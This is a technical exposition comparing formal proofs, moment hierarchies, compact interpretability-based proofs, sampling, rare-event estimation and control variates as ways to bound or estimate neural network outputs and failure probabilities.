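All these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so the order of operations can change the answer. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that verifiers use their own order of summation, and concludes that such methods are not sound in practice in the general case.

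### Bounds from moments

Proven intervals also exist for averages of polynomials. Suppose X lies between −1 and 1 and has a mean square of 1/3. The average of X⁴ is then at least 1/9, because it can't be less than the square of the mean square, and at most 1/3, because X⁴ never exceeds X². If we also know that the average of X⁶ is 1/7, we can narrow this interval. For any number c, X²(X² − c)² and (1 − X²)(X² − c)² are never negative, so their averages aren't either. Choosing the best c for each gives an interval from 0.178 to 0.219. The true value is 0.2 if X is uniform.

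Sum-of-squares moment hierarchies automate this reasoning. As *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025) explains, they replace a distribution with a finite list of its moments and impose conditions that the moments of every distribution satisfy. A computer then finds the lowest and highest values these conditions allow. Raising the hierarchy's order adds conditions and removes none, so the interval between these values cannot widen. *Learning Polynomial Activation Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a condition under which the bounds converge to the exact answer, and a test that can show when a finite order already gives that answer.

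Cumulant propagation sets an unknown cumulant to 0, while a moment hierarchy keeps every value that the known moments allow, as we did when we kept every covariance between 0.62 and 1. The hierarchy takes a lot of computation. With 100 variables, its main matrix has 101 rows at order 1, 5,151 at order 2 and 176,851 at order 3. Low orders can still be useful. *(DNN)^2* (2026) reports that the coarsest level of a related hierarchy gives bounds for networks that are consistently tighter than those from the standard method of this type, and often exact.

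### Compact proofs

Proofs can be much shorter if they use knowledge of how a particular network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on 151 small transformers they had trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Only about 17 million inputs are possible, so the researchers could also run each network on all of them to find its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 percent.

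Each network has a single attention head, the component that sets how much weight each number in the input gets. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is 1 smaller, so most of the weight goes to the largest number, and the network copies that number to its output.

The team wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies based on this understanding. Each gives a lower bound on accuracy. The team measured a proof's length by how much arithmetic it requires.

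| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| "Cubic" proof | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best "sub-cubic" proof | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof shows that a network must be right on an input if it is right on certain simpler inputs, each made from at most three different numbers in the original. This leaves far fewer inputs to check. The sub-cubic proofs save more work by grouping all the numbers well below the largest and assuming the worst about the group.

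The refinement missing from the last row corrects for ignoring a dependence, like the one between the two terms of x − x. Suppose one part of a network contributes about k and another part about −k, where k can be anything from 0 to 10. Their sum is always close to 0, but adding the lowest value of each gives −10. The refinement moves most of what the two parts share into one of them before taking the lowest values. This doubles the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

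### Errors without structure

To shorten the proofs further, Gross and colleagues replaced the matrices behind the attention scores with simple approximations and tried to bound what was left over. The scores come from a product of four matrices. In the network they studied most closely, the entries in any one row of the leftover product differ by less than 1.85. On the same scale, raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7, so the leftover part has little effect on the scores.

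But finding the 1.85 requires multiplying out the matrices, which a short proof is supposed to avoid. If we multiply them out but use only the most that the product can stretch a vector, the bound is 10.7. If we combine the most that each matrix can stretch a vector, it is 43. A measure that takes less computation, based on the sum of the squared entries in each matrix, gives 2,732. The scores for the numbers 0 and 63 differ by only about 440, so this last bound is too loose to show which number gets the most attention. A technique designed for the problem reduced the bound to 5.67 without multiplying out all four matrices, but its fastest version gave 97.

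The leftover matrices look like noise. A worst-case bound has to allow for the chance that each matrix stretches exactly the direction in which the previous one's output is largest, even though nothing suggests that they line up like this. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, so they call "compounding structureless errors" a key obstacle.

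The same problem arises with simple sums. Ten thousand errors of up to 0.001 each can add up to 10. If they all have size 0.001 and independent random signs, their total is typically about 0.1. A bound of 0.1 would be 100 times tighter, but it presumes independence, so it isn't proved. That assumption failed in the earlier example with 253 products, where the signs agreed.

To keep the guarantee, we would have to prove that the errors have no structure, which the Alignment Research Center says is hard in general. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. The center funded the work on compact proofs but considers provable guarantees unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. Gabriel Wu made a heuristic estimate for the same model by approximating the error terms instead of bounding them. The center reports that this estimate came much closer to the true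 accuracy than the proven lower bounds did.

### Later proofs

Some errors do have a structure that a proof can use. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add whole numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. They found that the hidden units together approximate the area under a curve, with each unit contributing one rectangle. The slope of the curve is at most 2, so the widths of the rectangles limit the error, much as a Taylor remainder would. Computing this bound takes time proportional to the number of parameters and doesn't require running the network on every pair of numbers.

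In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks to combine reorderings of five objects. Their verifier uses an explanation of a network to build an idealized version of it, checks that version with a single run, and then bounds how far the real network can differ from it. The check took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 percent of the networks. For about half, it guaranteed nothing, although all of them were fully accurate. The researchers found that in many of these cases their explanation didn't fit the network.

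The verifier must return a valid lower bound for any explanation, so a wrong explanation can make the bound useless but not false. Heuristic estimators lack this protection against cherry-picked arguments, and surprise accounting can even favour the wrong explanation.

None of these proofs covers a large model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to generate such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity in many layers with one shared list of features. To bound the error at each layer, the method multiplies the previous layer's bound by the most the current layer can amplify an error, then adds any new error. If every layer can double an error and adds 0.01 of new error, the bound after ten layers is 10.23. For a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gives useful bounds within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

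Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bounded how far interpretable stand-ins for parts of language models can differ from the originals when the input changes slightly. They searched for inputs that produce large differences to get a lower limit on the worst difference, and used a verifier to get an upper limit. Retraining one stand-in for GPT-2 with the verifier in mind reduced the upper limit by about 90 percent. Their verifier doesn't yet scale to a full model, so they treated each layer separately.

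### Sampling

Sampling requires no explanation of the network. Its mean squared error is the output variance divided by the number of samples, N, so its typical error is σ/√N, where σ is the output's standard deviation. Unnoticed correlations affect the error only through σ.

We usually don't know σ, and estimates of it from the samples can be inaccurate if a few rare inputs give huge outputs. If the output always lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error without using σ. With 95 percent confidence, the error is at most √(ln 40/(2N)), which is about 0.014 for 10,000 samples.

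This guarantee applies to the particular network being sampled. The remaining 5 percent is the chance of an unlucky draw of inputs, and more samples reduce it. In the theorems of Wu and colleagues, the unlucky draw is of the network's weights, so repeating the calculation doesn't help. But sampling takes many runs to reach high accuracy. If σ is 1, a typical error of 0.0001 takes 100 million runs.

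### Events that never occur in the samples

If an event has probability p, the chance that it never occurs in N samples is (1 − p)ᴺ. This equals 5 percent when p is about 3/N, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. After N samples without the event, we can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that its probability is below about 3/N.

A million samples without a failure give an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶ on the failure probability. They can't confirm an estimate of 10⁻⁹, because a probability 3,000 times higher would also fit the result. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) makes the same point about 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻²⁰, which sampling can't distinguish. But even one failure in a million samples would be strong evidence against an estimate of 10⁻⁹, because the chance of seeing any would be only 1 in 1,000 if the estimate were correct.

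*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ by dividing the path to the event into stages, each defined by a higher score than the last, and multiplying the chances of passing from one stage to the next. If a probability of 10⁻⁹ is split into nine stages with a chance of 1/10 each, 1,000 independent samples per stage give a typical error of about 28 percent. Direct sampling would need more than 10 billion runs for the same accuracy.

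Those samples are hard to get. Each stage after the first needs random inputs that passed the previous stage, and a common way to find them is to make small changes to inputs already found. This can miss a separate group of dangerous inputs entirely, in which case the estimate is too low and the samples show no sign of the error.

### Sampling the difference from a surrogate

Sampling can also use heuristic reasoning without depending on it. Suppose a simpler function g roughly approximates the network f, and we know the average of g exactly. We run both on the same N random inputs, average the difference f − g, and add the known average of g. The result is correct on average even if g approximates f poorly, and its typical error is the standard deviation of f − g divided by √N. Statisticians call g a control variate.

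In the two-input network, let z = x₁ − x₂, so the output is |z|. The averages of z² and z⁴ are exactly 1/6 and 1/15, so we can use either in a surrogate.

| Surrogate | Standard deviation of the difference | 95% margin of error with 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.236 | 0.0046 |
| z² | 0.075 | 0.0015 |
| 1.92z² − 1.23z⁴ | 0.038 | 0.0007 |
| −z² | 0.428 | 0.0084 |

The surrogate z² reduces the variance by a factor of 10, so it gives the same accuracy with a tenth of the samples. The surrogate −z² falls when the output rises, so it widens the margin, but the margin is still valid because we have sampled the surrogate's error directly.

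The heuristic estimate of 0.326 can't serve as a surrogate, because subtracting the same number from every output leaves the standard deviation unchanged. A useful heuristic argument has to supply a function that we can run on each input, such as a polynomial approximation to the network. We also need the function's exact average. If we only estimate that average heuristically, the margin doesn't include the error in that estimate. If the function takes much less compute to run than the network, we can instead measure its average separately with a far larger sample and include that sampling error in the margin.

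Samples can also test the heuristic estimate. Ten thousand ordinary samples would usually show that 0.326 is too low, and with the best surrogate in the table, about 250 would be enough. We have to fix the surrogate before we draw these samples, because the 95 percent no longer holds if someone tries many surrogates on one set of samples and reports the most convenient result.

Surrogates don't solve the problem of rare events. Suppose f is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and g is a simple rule that predicts catastrophes and has a known average of 10⁻⁹. If f and g agree on all of a million samples, we learn only that they disagree with probability below about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the true probability of catastrophe could be thousands of times higher than 10⁻⁹.

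Sampling also requires inputs that we can draw at random from the right distribution. Samples from today's users don't guarantee anything about what people will type next year or what an attacker will choose. Some inputs are easy to describe but practically impossible to generate. For example, a program could misbehave only when the SHA-256 hash of its input is all zeros, and no practical amount of sampling would find such an input. A proof that covers every possible input would cover these too.

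### How the methods compare

| Method | What it guarantees for this network | Cost | How later work can change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | The true value lies in the interval | Very high for tight bounds, unless we understand the network well | It can only narrow the interval |
| Sampling | With 95% confidence, the error is within about 2σ/√N | N runs of the network | More samples move and narrow the interval, which has a 5% chance of missing the true value |
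| Sampling with a surrogate | The same, with σ taken from the difference | N runs of both, plus finding the surrogate | As for sampling, and a better surrogate gives a narrower interval |
| Heuristic estimate | Nothing, although average-case bounds exist for some random networks | Often low | A new argument can move it by any amount the estimator allows |

A certified interval can also correct a heuristic estimate. If the estimate lies outside the interval, moving it to the nearer end reduces the error. If it lies inside, the error is at most the distance to the farther end. With 64 cells, the proven interval for the network with two inputs runs from 0.218 to 0.469, so the estimate of 0.326 can be off by at most 0.143. For ARC's example of a catastrophe with an estimated probability of 10⁻¹⁸, confirming the order of magnitude by sampling would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ runs without a failure. A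 useful certified bound would require a proof that the three conditions almost never occur together.
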